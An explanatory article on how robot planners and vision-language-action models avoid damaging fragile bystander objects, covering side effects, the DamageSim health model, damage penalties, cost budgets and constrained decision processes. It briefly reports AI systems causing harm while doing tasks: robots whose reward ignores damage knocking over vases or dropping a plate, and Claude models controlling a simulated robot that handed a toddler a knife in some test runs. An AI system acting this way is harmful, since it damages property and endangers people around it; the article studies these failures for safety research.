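# Avoiding damage to fragile objects in robot manipulation: how planners trade task completion against irreversible harm

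## Why a robot that does its task can still break things

Benchmarks for robot manipulation, in which machines grasp, push and carry objects, usually score only whether the robot completed its task, such as putting a cup on a shelf. Avoiding damage to surrounding objects is a separate requirement, and it conflicts with task completion even in ordinary settings. For example, an arm may have to fetch a mug from behind a wine glass on a kitchen shelf. The shortest reach passes close to the glass, and a longer route goes around it. If the arm knocks the glass to the floor and then returns with the mug, the usual scoring still counts that as a success.

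Current robots can complete a task and still cause damage. In *OopsieVerse*, Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) tested NVIDIA's GR00T, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. It opened a microwave door in a simulated home in 92% of attempts, but did so without damaging anything in only 4%. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested other models in a simulated kitchen and found that 38 to 56% of successful runs, depending on the model, broke at least one safety rule. Evidence from real homes is more anecdotal. The historian Emily Kate Genatowski lived for a year with a Unitree G1 humanoid, which broke a number of mugs and vases and all of her wine glasses, according to Alvy (2026), in *Convivir durante un año con un robot humanoide implica algunas «cuestiones prácticas»*. The robot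 has a laser scanner and depth cameras and detects obstacles, but it also gestures and is clumsy.

### The scene as a decision problem

Researchers usually model a scene like the one on the shelf as a Markov decision process, whose parts are easiest to see in the kitchen.

The *state* is everything relevant at one moment, including the angles of the arm's joints, whether the gripper is open, and where the mug and the glass are. An *action* is one short command, such as "move the gripper two centimetres forward". The *transition model*, written T(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′ if the robot takes action a in state s. When the gripper is right beside the glass, the model might give a 97% chance that the glass stays put, a 2% chance that it slides a little and a 1% chance that it topples. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action,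 not on earlier ones.

The *reward* R(s, a) is a number that the robot collects at each step. The part of it that scores only progress on the assigned job is the *task reward*; here it could be 1 when the mug arrives and 0 at every other step. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. The planner, or the training procedure, searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

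R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In a real kitchen the robot has only camera images and joint readings, which reveal part of the state, and the problem is then a *partially observable* Markov decision process, the form that Balaji and colleagues use.

The discount factor alone is enough to put the glass at risk. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the detour takes twenty steps more than the direct reach. Even if the arm is equally likely to get the mug by either route, it loses about 18% of the discounted reward by taking the detour (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82), and the reward has no term for the glass to offset that loss. It may not even be possible to write such a term. If the state records only where objects are, an intact glass and a cracked one in the same place are the same state, so the designer must first add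 a variable for damage.

Some robots plan without an explicit transition model. A vision-language-action model (VLA) learns its policy from demonstrations or from practice, often in a simulator that supplies the transitions. The same terms still apply, but the quantities they describe are harder to find inside the trained network.

### Side effects and irreversible harm

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example, in which a robot must move a box across a room and a vase of water stands in its path. If the designer rewards only moving the box, the robot will probably knock over the vase. The designer can penalise knocking over the vase, but it may not be feasible to identify and penalise every other kind of damage, such as short-circuiting an electrical socket or scratching a wall. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment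 in effect gives no weight to the rest, so a robot that optimises it may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on the task.

A *side effect* is a change the robot causes in its surroundings that the task did not require. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, gives two examples in *AI Safety* (2018). A robot that breaks a vase while carrying boxes has caused a side effect, because it could easily have gone around the vase. A robot making an omelette has to break some eggs, so the broken eggs are not a side effect. A detector that reported only that something fragile had broken could not distinguish these cases.

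"Required" is ambiguous, however. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) allows that some side effects are unavoidable. For example, if every road to the destination has puddles, a car cannot get there without driving through them. On a strict reading of Krakovna's definition, an unavoidable splash could count as necessary for the objective and therefore not as a side effect. A wider definition is more useful for the wine glass. Fetching a mug does not in itself call for breaking a glass, even if the shelf is so crowded that there is no other way to get the mug, and the robot can still leave the mug where it is.

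Many side effects are also harmless. Hardly anyone would mind if the robot slid the glass two centimetres to the left, even though the task did not require it. Which changes matter depends on what people care about, and Krakovna, in an interview with the podcast AXRP, doubted that a measure of a robot's impact could be both useful and independent of human values. One example in the interview was a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody would care if the water were ordinary, but the same motion could matter if the bucket held some special kind of water.

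The wine glass is a *bystander object*, meaning one that is near the robot but is neither the target nor a tool of the task. Harm to it is *irreversible* when no later action of the robot can undo the change. Saisubramanian and colleagues count a broken vase as irreversible whatever the robot's skills, whereas a marked wall can be repainted, perhaps with outside help. The robot can put back a glass that has slid along the shelf or tipped over without breaking, but it cannot restore a broken one. For objects that somebody could mend, reversibility can be a matter of degree. Asked about a vase that the robot glues back together, Krakovna answered that the repair takes time, so the intact vase is still less reachable than if the robot had gone around it.

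Irreversible harm deserves separate treatment because a robot can't correct it by looking at the result and planning again, the usual remedy for a bad plan. A robot can find out by trial how hard it may push a sugar box, but it can't try again with a wine glass it has broken. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a suite of small test environments for learning agents, therefore singles out irreversible or hard-to-reverse effects as the ones an agent should most try to minimize.

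### Three causes of breakage

Breakages that look the same on the kitchen floor can have different origins in the robot's software, and the repair depends on the origin.

A robot may knock over a vase because its reward function leaves out damage. Its transition model may predict the fall quite accurately, but the arm goes ahead anyway because the total reward is the same whether or not the vase breaks. Better prediction would not prevent this. Amodei and colleagues describe a wrong objective as one that leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". The designer has to change what the robot optimises, for instance by subtracting a penalty for breakage, and must then decide how large the penalty should be.

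Damage may instead be missing from the transition model. Suppose the designer subtracts a hundred points for a broken glass, but the planner's simulator treats the glass as a rigid body that can tip and roll but never break. The predicted probability of breakage is zero, so the expected penalty is also zero, however large the designer makes the deduction. Balaji and colleagues observe that most robot simulators are of this kind, and that the benchmarks built on them typically leave damage out of the definition of success too, so a trained policy can score highly even if it habitually slams doors. Saisubramanian and colleagues make the more general point that side effects can occur even when the objective is legitimate, because a model of an open environment always leaves something out. One case they document is a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and continued its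 cycle, smearing the mess around the house. Its goal of removing dirt was legitimate, but it presumably had no representation of dirt that spreads.

Finally, a planner may account for damage but do so inaccurately. It may set the penalty too low, overestimate the force needed to break a glass, or misplace the glass by three centimetres. *Manipulation Planning Among Movable Obstacles Using Physics-Based Adaptive Motion Primitives* (Saxena, Saleem and Likhachev, 2021) describes a planner that used a physics simulator to check every plan against rules for each object, such as whether the robot may touch, tilt or topple it. The team ran 39 plans that were valid in simulation on a real two-armed PR2 robot, and the robot broke a rule in 7 of them. Breaking a rule here means something like tilting an object too far, not necessarily smashing it. The main causes were errors in locating the objects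 and inaccurate friction values, even though the team had measured friction beforehand by tilting the table until each object began to slide. Balaji and colleagues, who include damage in the simulator, acknowledge that their damage models only approximate the physics and that users must set each object's parameters by hand.

A robot that misjudges the current state of its surroundings can do the same harm as one that misjudges the physics. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention a vacuum cleaner in South Korea that mistook the hair of a woman asleep on the floor for dust and locked onto it. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude models that were nearly always safe in written hypotheticals often misread their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. One model brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100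 runs. The researchers designed these tests to bring out failures, so the rate doesn't estimate how often this would happen in a home.

This division is similar to the one Amodei and colleagues draw between a designer who specified the wrong objective and one who specified the right objective but had insufficient data or a poor model. After an accident, an engineer can use it to find the fault by checking what the robot predicted just before it moved. If the robot predicted a broken glass, the reward is at fault. If the software had no way to represent a broken glass, the transition model is at fault. If it gave breakage a probability of 1% but glasses break 10% of the time, the model includes breakage but underestimates its probability. A VLA may not make such a prediction, so the engineer has to examine the demonstrations and the simulator that shaped the policy, which is slower and less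 conclusive.

### The mug and the glass in numbers

To compare methods it helps to put figures on the scene. These are illustrative; no experiment produced them.

| Option | Delivers the mug | Breaks the glass |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reach | 95% | 10% |
| Detour | 85% | 1% |
| Stop | 0% | 0% |

The detour fails more often because the arm must approach the mug from an awkward side, where it loses its grip more easily. The detour still occasionally breaks a glass because the arm's motion and cameras are imperfect. The table doesn't account for time, so the discount factor isn't needed.

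A reach counts as a success if it delivers the mug, even if it breaks the glass. Of 100 direct reaches, 95 deliver the mug and 10 break the glass, so at least five do both. A benchmark that records only delivery would not distinguish those reaches from deliveries that leave the glass intact.

A planner can mishandle the probability of breakage in three ways. If the reward omits damage, the probabilities are available but don't affect which action the planner chooses. If the transition model omits damage, the planner assigns every action a zero probability of breakage. If the model includes damage but is inaccurate, the planner may estimate a 2% chance that a direct reach will break the glass when the glass actually breaks in 10% of attempts.

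### Why not forbid all contact?

Much of classical motion planning relies on the rule that the arm may touch the mug and nothing else. This rule works well when a free path exists and the robot can follow it accurately, but it fails as a general solution.

Strict prohibitions are part of the problem. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, note that hard constraints suit cases in which the designer knows exactly what the robot must avoid. They are too rigid as a general criterion. A ban on irreversible change would stop a robot from breaking eggs to make an omelette, even if its owner wanted one.

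Clutter is a more immediate problem. In *Learning to Nudge*, Jin, Shinde and colleagues (2026) point out that a home robot that strictly avoided collisions could not reach anything beyond the first row of a pantry. People reach the glass in the back by nudging the things in front of it. A full shelf may have no contact-free path. *Planning for Complex Non-prehensile Manipulation Among Movable Objects* (2023) shows such a shelf, where the arm cannot extract its target until it moves some of the other objects aside.

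*IMPACT* (Ling, Owalekar and colleagues, 2025) compared planners that avoid all contact with one that allows contact with objects able to tolerate it. In its opening example, a spice jar stands behind a toy bear and a wine glass, and the sensible course is to push the bear and spare the glass. Across 20 simulated scenes, the planners that looked only for collision-free paths succeeded in 15 to 29% of trials, while the one that allowed contact succeeded in 74%. Success meant reaching the target with limited contact and without shifting any fragile object by 10 centimetres or more. A glass that slid nine centimetres would pass, and the study did not test whether it would have cracked. The scenes were also deliberately crowded, so the gap would surely be smaller in a tidy kitchen.

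In those trials, forbidding contact in the plan did not keep the arm from touching things. With one common planning method, the arm that was supposed to avoid all contact reached the target in 67% of trials, but only 29% qualified as successes. The planned paths were free of collisions, but the arm still hit obstacles, in part because its joints could not follow the paths smoothly.

Under a no-contact rule, the robot fetching the mug from the shelf takes the detour as long as it exists. If someone puts a cereal box beside the glass and closes the gap, the robot can only stop, and it delivers no mugs, although it could have pushed the box aside without harming anything. To push the box and still protect the glass, the robot needs to treat the two objects differently. Saxena and colleagues make the same distinction between a box of sugar, which a robot may handle freely, and a cup of coffee,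 which it may not tilt or topple.

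## Writing damage into the model of the world

Most robot simulators leave out breakage to save computation, so a wine glass that falls off the shelf lands unharmed. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of why skills learned in simulation fail on real robot hands, explains that simulators mostly treat objects as rigid bodies with simplified surfaces and leave out much of how materials deform because modelling it takes a lot of computation. A policy can practise for a million episodes in such a simulator without breaking a glass, so it has no experience from which to learn to handle fragile objects carefully.

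A rule that subtracts points when a glass ends up on the floor would not penalise the robot for crushing the glass where it stood. Balaji and colleagues call such task-specific rules brittle and hard to scale. Specialised engineering software can instead compute how a material fractures, but it needs detailed material data that robot simulators don't have.

OopsieVerse falls between the two. It is built around DamageSim, a plug-in that estimates damage from quantities an ordinary simulator already computes, such as contact forces. DamageSim works with the simulators OmniGibson, which runs on NVIDIA's Omniverse, and RoboCasa, which runs on the MuJoCo physics engine. OopsieVerse also includes OopsieBench, a set of household tasks.

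### The health state

DamageSim gives every tracked object, including the robot, a *health state*, a number that starts at 100 and falls with damage, reaching 0 when the object is completely destroyed. Many objects, such as a cabinet with a drawer, consist of several rigid parts, or links. Each link has its own health, and the object's health is the lowest among its links.

At every step of the physics simulation, DamageSim subtracts the damage from three sources:

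h(t) = h(t − 1) − [d_mech(t) + d_therm(t) + d_fluid(t)]

The three terms stand for mechanical, thermal and fluid damage. None of them can be negative, so health never recovers and harm is irreversible in the model. The state of the decision problem is now the pair (s, h), which distinguishes a cracked glass from an intact one. The designer can subtract lost health from the reward, include health in the policy's observations, or end the episode when an object's health reaches zero.

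In DamageSim, an object's health has no effect on its physics. A glass with a health of 0 counts as broken, but it still stands, rolls and holds wine, and it leaves no shards. The robot can keep using it unless the designer ends the episode.

### From contact forces to lost health

For mechanical damage, DamageSim reads the force at each contact point on a link and the link's acceleration. It splits each force into components parallel and perpendicular to the acceleration, then sums the magnitudes of each component over all contact points to get F∥ and F⊥.

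The first sum is meant to capture blows that abruptly change the object's motion, such as a gripper hitting the glass or the glass hitting the floor. The second captures sustained pressure. Because DamageSim adds the sizes of the forces, opposing forces don't cancel. When two fingers squeeze an egg from opposite sides, the egg barely moves, but both forces add to the total.

The load on the link is a weighted sum, and damage begins once the load exceeds a threshold E:

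ε = αF∥ + βF⊥

d_mech = Λ · max(ε − E, 0)

The weights α and β express how sensitive the object is to blows and to pressure. The rate Λ is the number of health points lost in one step for each newton above the threshold. Without a threshold, objects would lose health even at rest, since a shelf pushes up on a 200-gram glass with about 2 newtons.

For example, suppose α = β = 1, the threshold is 5 newtons and the rate is 10. A contact with 6 newtons along the acceleration and 4 across it produces a load of 10 newtons. That is 5 above the threshold, so one step removes 50 of the object's 100 health points, and a second identical step would destroy it.

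For a wine glass, Balaji and colleagues chose α = 1, β = 0.5, a threshold of 15 and a rate of 100. With these values, the same contact produces a load of only 8 and does no harm, but a load of 16 takes all 100 points in a single step. The modelled glass is therefore almost always either intact or destroyed, which is roughly how real glass behaves. A box of crackers has α = 0.1, β = 0.8, a threshold of 200 and a rate of 1, so it withstands most knocks, is more vulnerable to crushing and deteriorates gradually.

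### The time step changes the damage

DamageSim subtracts damage at every physics step, but the published formulas have no term for how long a step lasts. Total damage therefore depends on the step length, a simulator setting unrelated to the object.

The effect is simplest for steady pressure. Suppose a gripper exceeds an object's threshold by 1 newton for a tenth of a second, and the rate is 1. The object loses 10 points with steps of 0.01 seconds, and 50 with steps of 0.002 seconds. Both step lengths are realistic, because *GS-Playground* (2026), which presents a new robot simulator, used them to test how well a simulated gripper holds an object under different physics engines while the arm shakes it.

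Collisions can be even more sensitive. For a rigid collision, a physics engine naturally computes an impulse, which is force multiplied by time. According to NVIDIA's *Contact Binding*, part of the documentation for its PhysX engine, the reported force is the impulse divided by the time step. ROS's *b2ContactImpulse Struct Reference* explains that Box2D, a two-dimensional physics engine, reports impulses instead because the forces in a rigid collision "may approach infinity" within a step.

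If a knock speeds up a 200-gram glass by half a metre per second within one time step, the impulse is 0.1 newton-seconds. The reported force is 6 newtons at 60 steps per second, 12 at 120 and 24 at 240. With the published wine-glass values, the first two forces do no damage, and the third does nine times the damage needed to destroy the glass.

This calculation assumes that the engine resolves the whole collision in one step. MuJoCo softens contacts, according to *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021), so its peak forces probably vary less with the step length, but shorter steps still mean more subtractions. Comparisons between policies remain fair as long as everyone uses the same simulator and settings. However, a designer could not use the wine glass's 15-newton threshold as its breaking strength in another simulator or a real kitchen.

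### Heat and liquid

Thermal damage follows the same pattern. Each object has an upper and a lower temperature limit, and it loses health in proportion to how far its temperature is outside them. A laptop has an upper limit of 50 degrees and loses 0.1 points per step for each degree above it, so at 60 degrees it loses one point per step and is ruined after a hundred steps.

For liquids, DamageSim counts the simulated liquid particles touching each link. The laptop tolerates 20 particles and then loses 5 points per step for each additional one. If 25 particles stay on it, it lasts four steps. The result presumably also depends on how finely the simulator divides the water into particles. Only the OmniGibson version models heat and liquid damage, because that simulator supplies temperatures and particles.

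### Learning from careful and careless demonstrations

OopsieBench has 32 tasks based on 21 designs, some of which exist in both simulators. Most tasks offer both a shortcut that risks damage and a safer way that takes more care. In one task, which is close to the mug example, the robot has to fit a cereal box onto a shelf that already holds a wine glass, two glass bottles, a bag of flour and a box of crackers.

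Balaji and colleagues first asked whether health data could improve imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy human demonstrations. Operators steered the simulated robot through five tasks: shelving the cereal box, lifting an egg, adding wood to a fire, pouring water near a laptop and wiping a countertop. In half the sessions they saw a live health bar for each object, and damaged objects could also turn red. The bars revealed damage outside the camera's view, such as when a wine bottle fell behind the furniture. The number of demonstrations is unclear because the table of tasks adds up to 360, but the main text gives 90 and the conclusion 450.

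The team then trained policies on five versions of the data:

- all the demonstrations
- only those recorded with health bars
- only those recorded without them
- all except episodes in which any object's health fell below 95
- all except individual moments that led to too much damage within the next eight steps

Each policy made 30 attempts per task. A completion counted as safe if every object's health stayed above 95.

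Policies trained on all the data, or only on demonstrations without health bars, usually finished the task but often did damage. In countertop wiping, the policy trained on all the data completed the task every time, but only 35% of its attempts were safe. The damage in this task is to the robot itself, which can strain its arm by pressing too hard, so the figure isn't evidence about nearby objects. In the shelf task, which is more relevant, the policy trained on the filtered episodes more often moved towards the side without fragile objects, even though it had to push the bag to make room.

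Across the five tasks, both the health bars and the filtering raised safe completion substantially and lowered overall completion slightly. The health bars are useful because they improve the data at the source, whereas filtering discards some of it. But the filtered policies had an advantage in the test, because the formula that selected their training data also scored their attempts. They would have scored well even if all the thresholds had been far from the real ones.

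### Learning from a damage penalty

The next set of experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error. The reward was the task reward minus a damage penalty:

r = R_task − w(d_mech + d_therm + d_fluid)

where w sets how much damage counts against progress on the task.

The penalty's effect was clearest when the robot had to place a plate on a counter. The robot started with the plate in its gripper, above the counter, and earned more reward the closer the plate came to its target. With the task reward alone, it learned to drop the plate, which was the fastest way down, and almost none of its attempts were safe. With the damage penalty added and w set to 2, a policy trained from scratch learned to set the plate down gently, and over 80% of its attempts were safe.

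The other two experiments started from policies that had already learned from demonstrations. In one, the robot moved a cup of water near electronics. The policy had learned from 50 demonstrations, half of them unsafe, and it always completed the task but safely only 20% of the time. After another 30,000 simulation steps with the penalty, safe completion reached 100%. In this experiment, the training episode also ended, with a large deduction, as soon as any object's health reached zero.

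Shelving the cereal box proved harder. For this task the team used diffusion steering, which leaves the trained policy unchanged and learns only how to choose the random noise from which the policy generates each motion. Safe completion rose from 13% to 33%, while overall completion stayed about the same. The gain may have been smaller because steering can only choose among motions the original policy can produce, and that policy had learned from operators who couldn't see the damage they were doing, though the tasks also differ in difficulty.

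### Testing an existing robot model

Balaji and colleagues also ran NVIDIA's GR00T on eight tasks without any further training. The microwave door was the most lopsided result.

| Task | Completed | Completed without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Open microwave door | 92% | 4% |
| Open single door | 92% | 32% |
| Turn on microwave | 92% | 12% |
| Turn on stove | 88% | 8% |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% |
| Pick up scrubber | 28% | 8% |
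| Move item from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% |
| Attach camera to tripod | 8% | 4% |

The paper reports 30 attempts per task, but every percentage is a multiple of four, which fits 25 attempts better. With 25 attempts, 4% would be a single attempt. The gaps for the doors and switches are far too large for this discrepancy to matter.

It is harder to judge how serious the damage was. This test was stricter than the one for imitation learning because any damage disqualified an attempt. In most of the door and switch tasks, the damage was expected to fall on the robot and the thing it was operating, not on other objects nearby. Small overloads also add up quickly. The robot loses 0.2 points of health per step for each newton above 70, so leaning on a door with a sustained force of 80 newtons takes off 2 points per step. At 60 steps per second, the robot loses all its health in under a second.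 An average health of 34 out of 100 in the microwave-door task could therefore mean that the door was badly damaged or that the robot briefly pushed somewhat too hard.

In the counter-to-microwave task, GR00T did no damage in any of the attempts it completed, so the gap between the two columns is zero. But average health across all attempts was only 29. The harmless completions, a fifth of all attempts, account for 20 of those points, so health in the failed attempts must have averaged about 12. The rate of safe completion doesn't reflect this damage because it counts harmless and destructive failures the same way.

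The team also tried π0, another vision-language-action model, on the four RoboCasa tasks. It completed 17.5% of its attempts, none of them safely, while GR00T completed 73%, and 18% safely.

### From simulation to a real arm

The best evidence that this carries over to real objects comes from trials on a Franka Panda, a common research arm. Two policies trained in simulation each made 10 attempts at shelving the cereal box and 10 at pouring water near a laptop. One had learned from the demonstrations filtered by health. The other, the baseline, had learned from those recorded without health bars, according to the paper, or from all the data, according to the Balaji and colleagues project page.

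| Outcome over both tasks | Baseline | Filtered by health |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 70% | 75% |
| Completed safely | 5% | 65% |
| Unsafe behaviour | 75% | 15% |

Unsafe behaviour fell from 15 of 20 attempts to 3 of 20, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The paper calls this a 60% reduction, but it is a drop of 60 percentage points, or 80% in relative terms. The filtered policy kept the water further from the laptop, and it made space on the shelf by pushing the crackers rather than the glass bottles.

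The researchers couldn't measure the health of a real bottle directly, so they judged safety by what they could see. They counted toppling a fragile object or spilling water on the laptop as unsafe. The trials therefore show that the policy learned which objects to stay away from. They don't test whether DamageSim sets a bottle's breaking point correctly, because a policy that avoids the bottle altogether doesn't depend on where that point is.

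This kind of lesson is also the most likely to transfer to a real robot. *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a review of manipulation by touch, notes that methods relying mainly on geometry sometimes transfer with little or no adjustment, though reliable transfer in general remains an open problem. How gently to grip a glass depends on forces, for which the simulator is less reliable. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, argues that most writing on the gap between simulated and real touch asserts a cause without measuring one, and that where researchers have found the cause, it is usually perception or the motors rather than contact physics. In one project, solid objects passed into each other when real motions were replayed in simulation, because the estimated positions were wrong. An error in the simulated contact physics, or one in perception or the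 motors, could be enough to break the wine glass.

### What a real robot can sense instead of health

The policies on the Franka arm took object positions and the arm's joint readings as input. They had learned behaviors that tend to preserve health, but they could not detect when they were damaging something. To react in time, a robot needs a signal it can measure.

Force is the obvious candidate, and a robot can sometimes estimate it without a dedicated sensor. In *Proprioceptive Finger Force Estimation for Reliable Box Manipulation*, Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) estimated the force on each finger of a robot hand from the difference between where the motors told the finger to go and where it went. A finger that stops short is pressing on something, so the method treats the shortfall as the stretch of a spring and then corrects the force estimate with a neural network. The team trained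 the network on real measurements because simulated forces didn't match the real ones closely enough. The estimates were off by about a quarter of a newton on average, over a range of 0 to 20 newtons.

Each finger then closed if its force was more than 1 newton below the target, opened if it was more than 1 newton above, and otherwise held still. The robot successfully placed all ten boxes with or without this feedback, but it damaged three without it and none with it. This difference could be due to chance, though it is in the expected direction.

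In *Learning Gentle Grasping Using Vision, Sound, and Touch*, Nakahara and Calandra (2025) used the noise of a grasp to indicate how gentle it was. They trained a model on over 1,500 grasps to predict from camera images and touch whether a planned grasp would be both stable and gentle. With this model, the robot achieved such grasps at a rate 17% higher than with a vision-only model. Because the robot makes the prediction before it grasps, it can choose a gentler grip.

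Both methods concern the object in the robot's hand. The wine glass beside the mug is more likely to be hit by the robot's elbow or forearm, or knocked over by another object sliding into it, and the robot can't detect either from the forces at its fingertips.

### Who sets the thresholds?

Users have to enter weights, thresholds and rates by hand for each object in DamageSim. Balaji and colleagues provide values for their own objects and suggest that users start with the values for a similar object and adjust them for a new one. They argue that this takes little expertise because the aim is a reasonable proxy for unsafe contact, not an exact model of the material.

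However, some of the published values are hard to justify physically. The wine glass and the beer bottle have identical settings, although a beer bottle is much sturdier, and the water glass has a threshold more than three times theirs. The table has no entry for an egg, although one of the tasks is to lift one. The formulas also ignore where a force lands and how large an area it acts on. The base of a wine glass could withstand a push that would snap the stem, but a user could represent this only by splitting the glass into separate links with their own settings.

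Errors of this kind matter less when a robot is being taught to push the crackers instead of the bottles, because the settings only have to rank the objects correctly by fragility. But deciding whether the arm may nudge the wine glass aside on its way to the mug requires an accurate estimate of how much force that particular glass will take. If the threshold is too high, the planner will approve pushes that break the glass, and if it is too low, the robot will leave mugs it could have fetched.

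Balaji and colleagues expect that language models and vision-language models could fill in most of the values from common knowledge. *Exp-Force* (2026) is a partial precedent. Its system photographs an object with a camera on the robot's wrist, has a vision-language model describe it, looks up earlier grasps of similar objects, and uses them to estimate the smallest grip force that will lift the object without letting it slip. DamageSim instead needs the smallest force that breaks the object, and a robot can't collect examples of that without breaking things.

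## Penalties, cost budgets and safety gates in training

Even a robot that knows exactly how likely each motion is to break the glass needs a rule for weighing that risk against delivering the mug. The simplest rule is a damage penalty like the one in OopsieVerse, but it subtracts w from the reward for each broken glass instead of each lost health point. If a delivered mug is worth 1, the expected reward of each option is its delivery rate minus w times its breakage rate.

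| Option | Expected reward | w = 0.5 | w = 10 | w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reach | 0.95 − 0.10w | 0.90 | −0.05 | −9.05 |
| Detour | 0.85 − 0.01w | 0.845 | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The direct reach delivers 10 more mugs per hundred attempts than the detour but breaks 9 more glasses, so the two score equally when w is 10/9, or about 1.11. The detour and stopping score equally when w is 85. The direct reach therefore scores best when w is below 1.11, the detour scores best between 1.11 and 85, and stopping, which leaves the mug on the shelf, scores best above 85.

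The penalty w sets how many delivered mugs one glass is worth. The designer doesn't need a precise value here, because every value between 2 and 80 leads to the same behaviour. But that range depends on the kitchen. If a more crowded shelf raised the detour's breakage rate to 5%, the robot would take the detour only for values between 2 and 17. With a w of 20, it would take the detour in the first kitchen but stay still in the second.

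### A budget for breakage

A *cost budget* instead puts an upper limit on expected damage and keeps it separate from the reward. Suppose the owner accepts a broken glass in 5% of attempts. The direct reach breaks too many and the detour far fewer than the limit allows, so the best policy alternates between them at random. If p is the probability of a direct reach, the budget requires

0.10p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.05

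which gives p = 0.44. The robot takes the direct reach 44% of the time, takes the detour otherwise, and delivers the mug in 89.4% of attempts.

In a thousand attempts this robot breaks about 50 glasses, 44 of them on direct reaches. It could have taken a safer detour each of those 44 times, but detours break so few glasses that the budget leaves room for some direct reaches. A limit on the average permits individual breakages and gives the robot no reason to break fewer glasses than the limit allows. If someone moved the glass so that direct reaches broke it only 5% of the time, the robot would always reach directly, although the detour would still break four fewer glasses per hundred attempts, whereas with a penalty of 10 it would keep taking the detour.

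*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) uses a small decision problem to show how widely damage can vary when only its expected value is limited. Each move to the left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage. If damage may never exceed five units, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then stops. If only the expected damage may not exceed five units, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. This policy does no damage in a sixth of episodes and more than ten units in about 13%.

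*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes the stricter rule that total cost must stay within the limit with probability 1. *Saute RL* (2022) develops one way to train for this, which adds the remaining budget to the state so that the policy's actions can depend on how much more damage is allowed. This doesn't help much with a single wine glass, because even the detour breaks the glass 1% of the time, so a robot that must never break it can only stop. Tail-risk criteria limit the average cost of the worst few per cent of attempts, which is stricter than limiting the overall average but less strict than limiting every attempt.

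### The constrained decision problem

A *constrained Markov decision process* is an ordinary one with a cost function c(s, a) and a limit d added. In the kitchen, c is 1 at the step when the glass breaks and 0 at every other step. The task is to find the policy π that maximises

J_r(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(s_t, a_t)]

while keeping

J_c(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d

There can also be several costs, each with its own limit. Costs are discounted as rewards are, so with γ at 0.99, a glass that breaks at step 100 counts only 37% as much toward the limit as one that breaks at the start.

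The usual way to solve such a problem is through its Lagrangian, which turns the limit back into a penalty:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The multiplier λ, which cannot be negative, replaces w. For the mug, again without discounting, λ is 1.11 at the solution, where the direct reach and the detour both score 0.839. Adding back λd, which is 0.056, gives 0.894, the delivery rate of the best mixture. The multiplier also measures how much the delivery rate depends on the limit, since raising the limit by one percentage point would raise the delivery rate by 1.11 points.

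Tightening the budget can make the multiplier jump. With any budget between 1% and 10%, the robot mixes direct reaches with detours and the multiplier stays at 1.11. With a budget of 0.5%, it has to mix detours with stopping, the multiplier rises to 85, and deliveries fall to 42.5%. An owner who tightens the budget from 2% to 0.5% may not notice that they have gone from valuing a glass at about one mug to valuing it at 85 mugs.

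In training, the designer chooses d and the algorithm searches for λ. After each batch of attempts it applies

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c − d))

where α is a step size. If the robot breaks too many glasses, the penalty rises, and if it breaks fewer than the budget allows, the penalty falls.

For the mug, this search never settles. While λ is below 1.11, the best response is always to reach directly, which exceeds the budget by 5 points, so λ rises. Once λ passes 1.11, the best response is always to take the detour, which is 4 points under budget, so λ falls again. Over a long run, the robot reaches directly four ninths (44%) of the time, which matches the ideal mixture. But if the engineer stops training and saves the current policy, that policy breaks the glass either 10% of the time or 1%. No fixed λ makes the ideal mixture the single best policy, because at 1.11 every mixture scores the same.

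This is a general weakness of fixed penalties. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) demonstrate it with a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible in a third region between them. No fixed weighting of the three rewards teaches it to do this. Their method keeps updating the multiplier while the robot works and gives the policy its current value as an input. A kitchen robot using this method would become more careful after breaking a glass and less careful after many deliveries without breakage. They prove that the robot's long-run average stays within the limit, but this does not rule out individual breakages.

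### Training a robot model under a budget

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the constrained approach to vision-language-action models in *SafeVLA*. They trained a simulated one-armed mobile robot in computer-generated houses, using 150,000 scenes and a library of 800,000 objects. Their benchmark, Safety-CHORES, has three tasks: finding an object in the house, picking up an object from a surface in front of the robot, and fetching, which combines the two.

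The robot incurs a cost of 1 for each violation, of which there are five types:

- *corners*: it gets stuck or collides repeatedly in a tight space
- *blind spots*: it hits something it saw earlier but can no longer see
- *fragile collections*: while handling one object, it disturbs others crowded around it
- *critical points*: it makes a precariously placed object fall, such as a knife at the edge of a table
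- *dangerous equipment*: it touches something hazardous, such as a stove that is on

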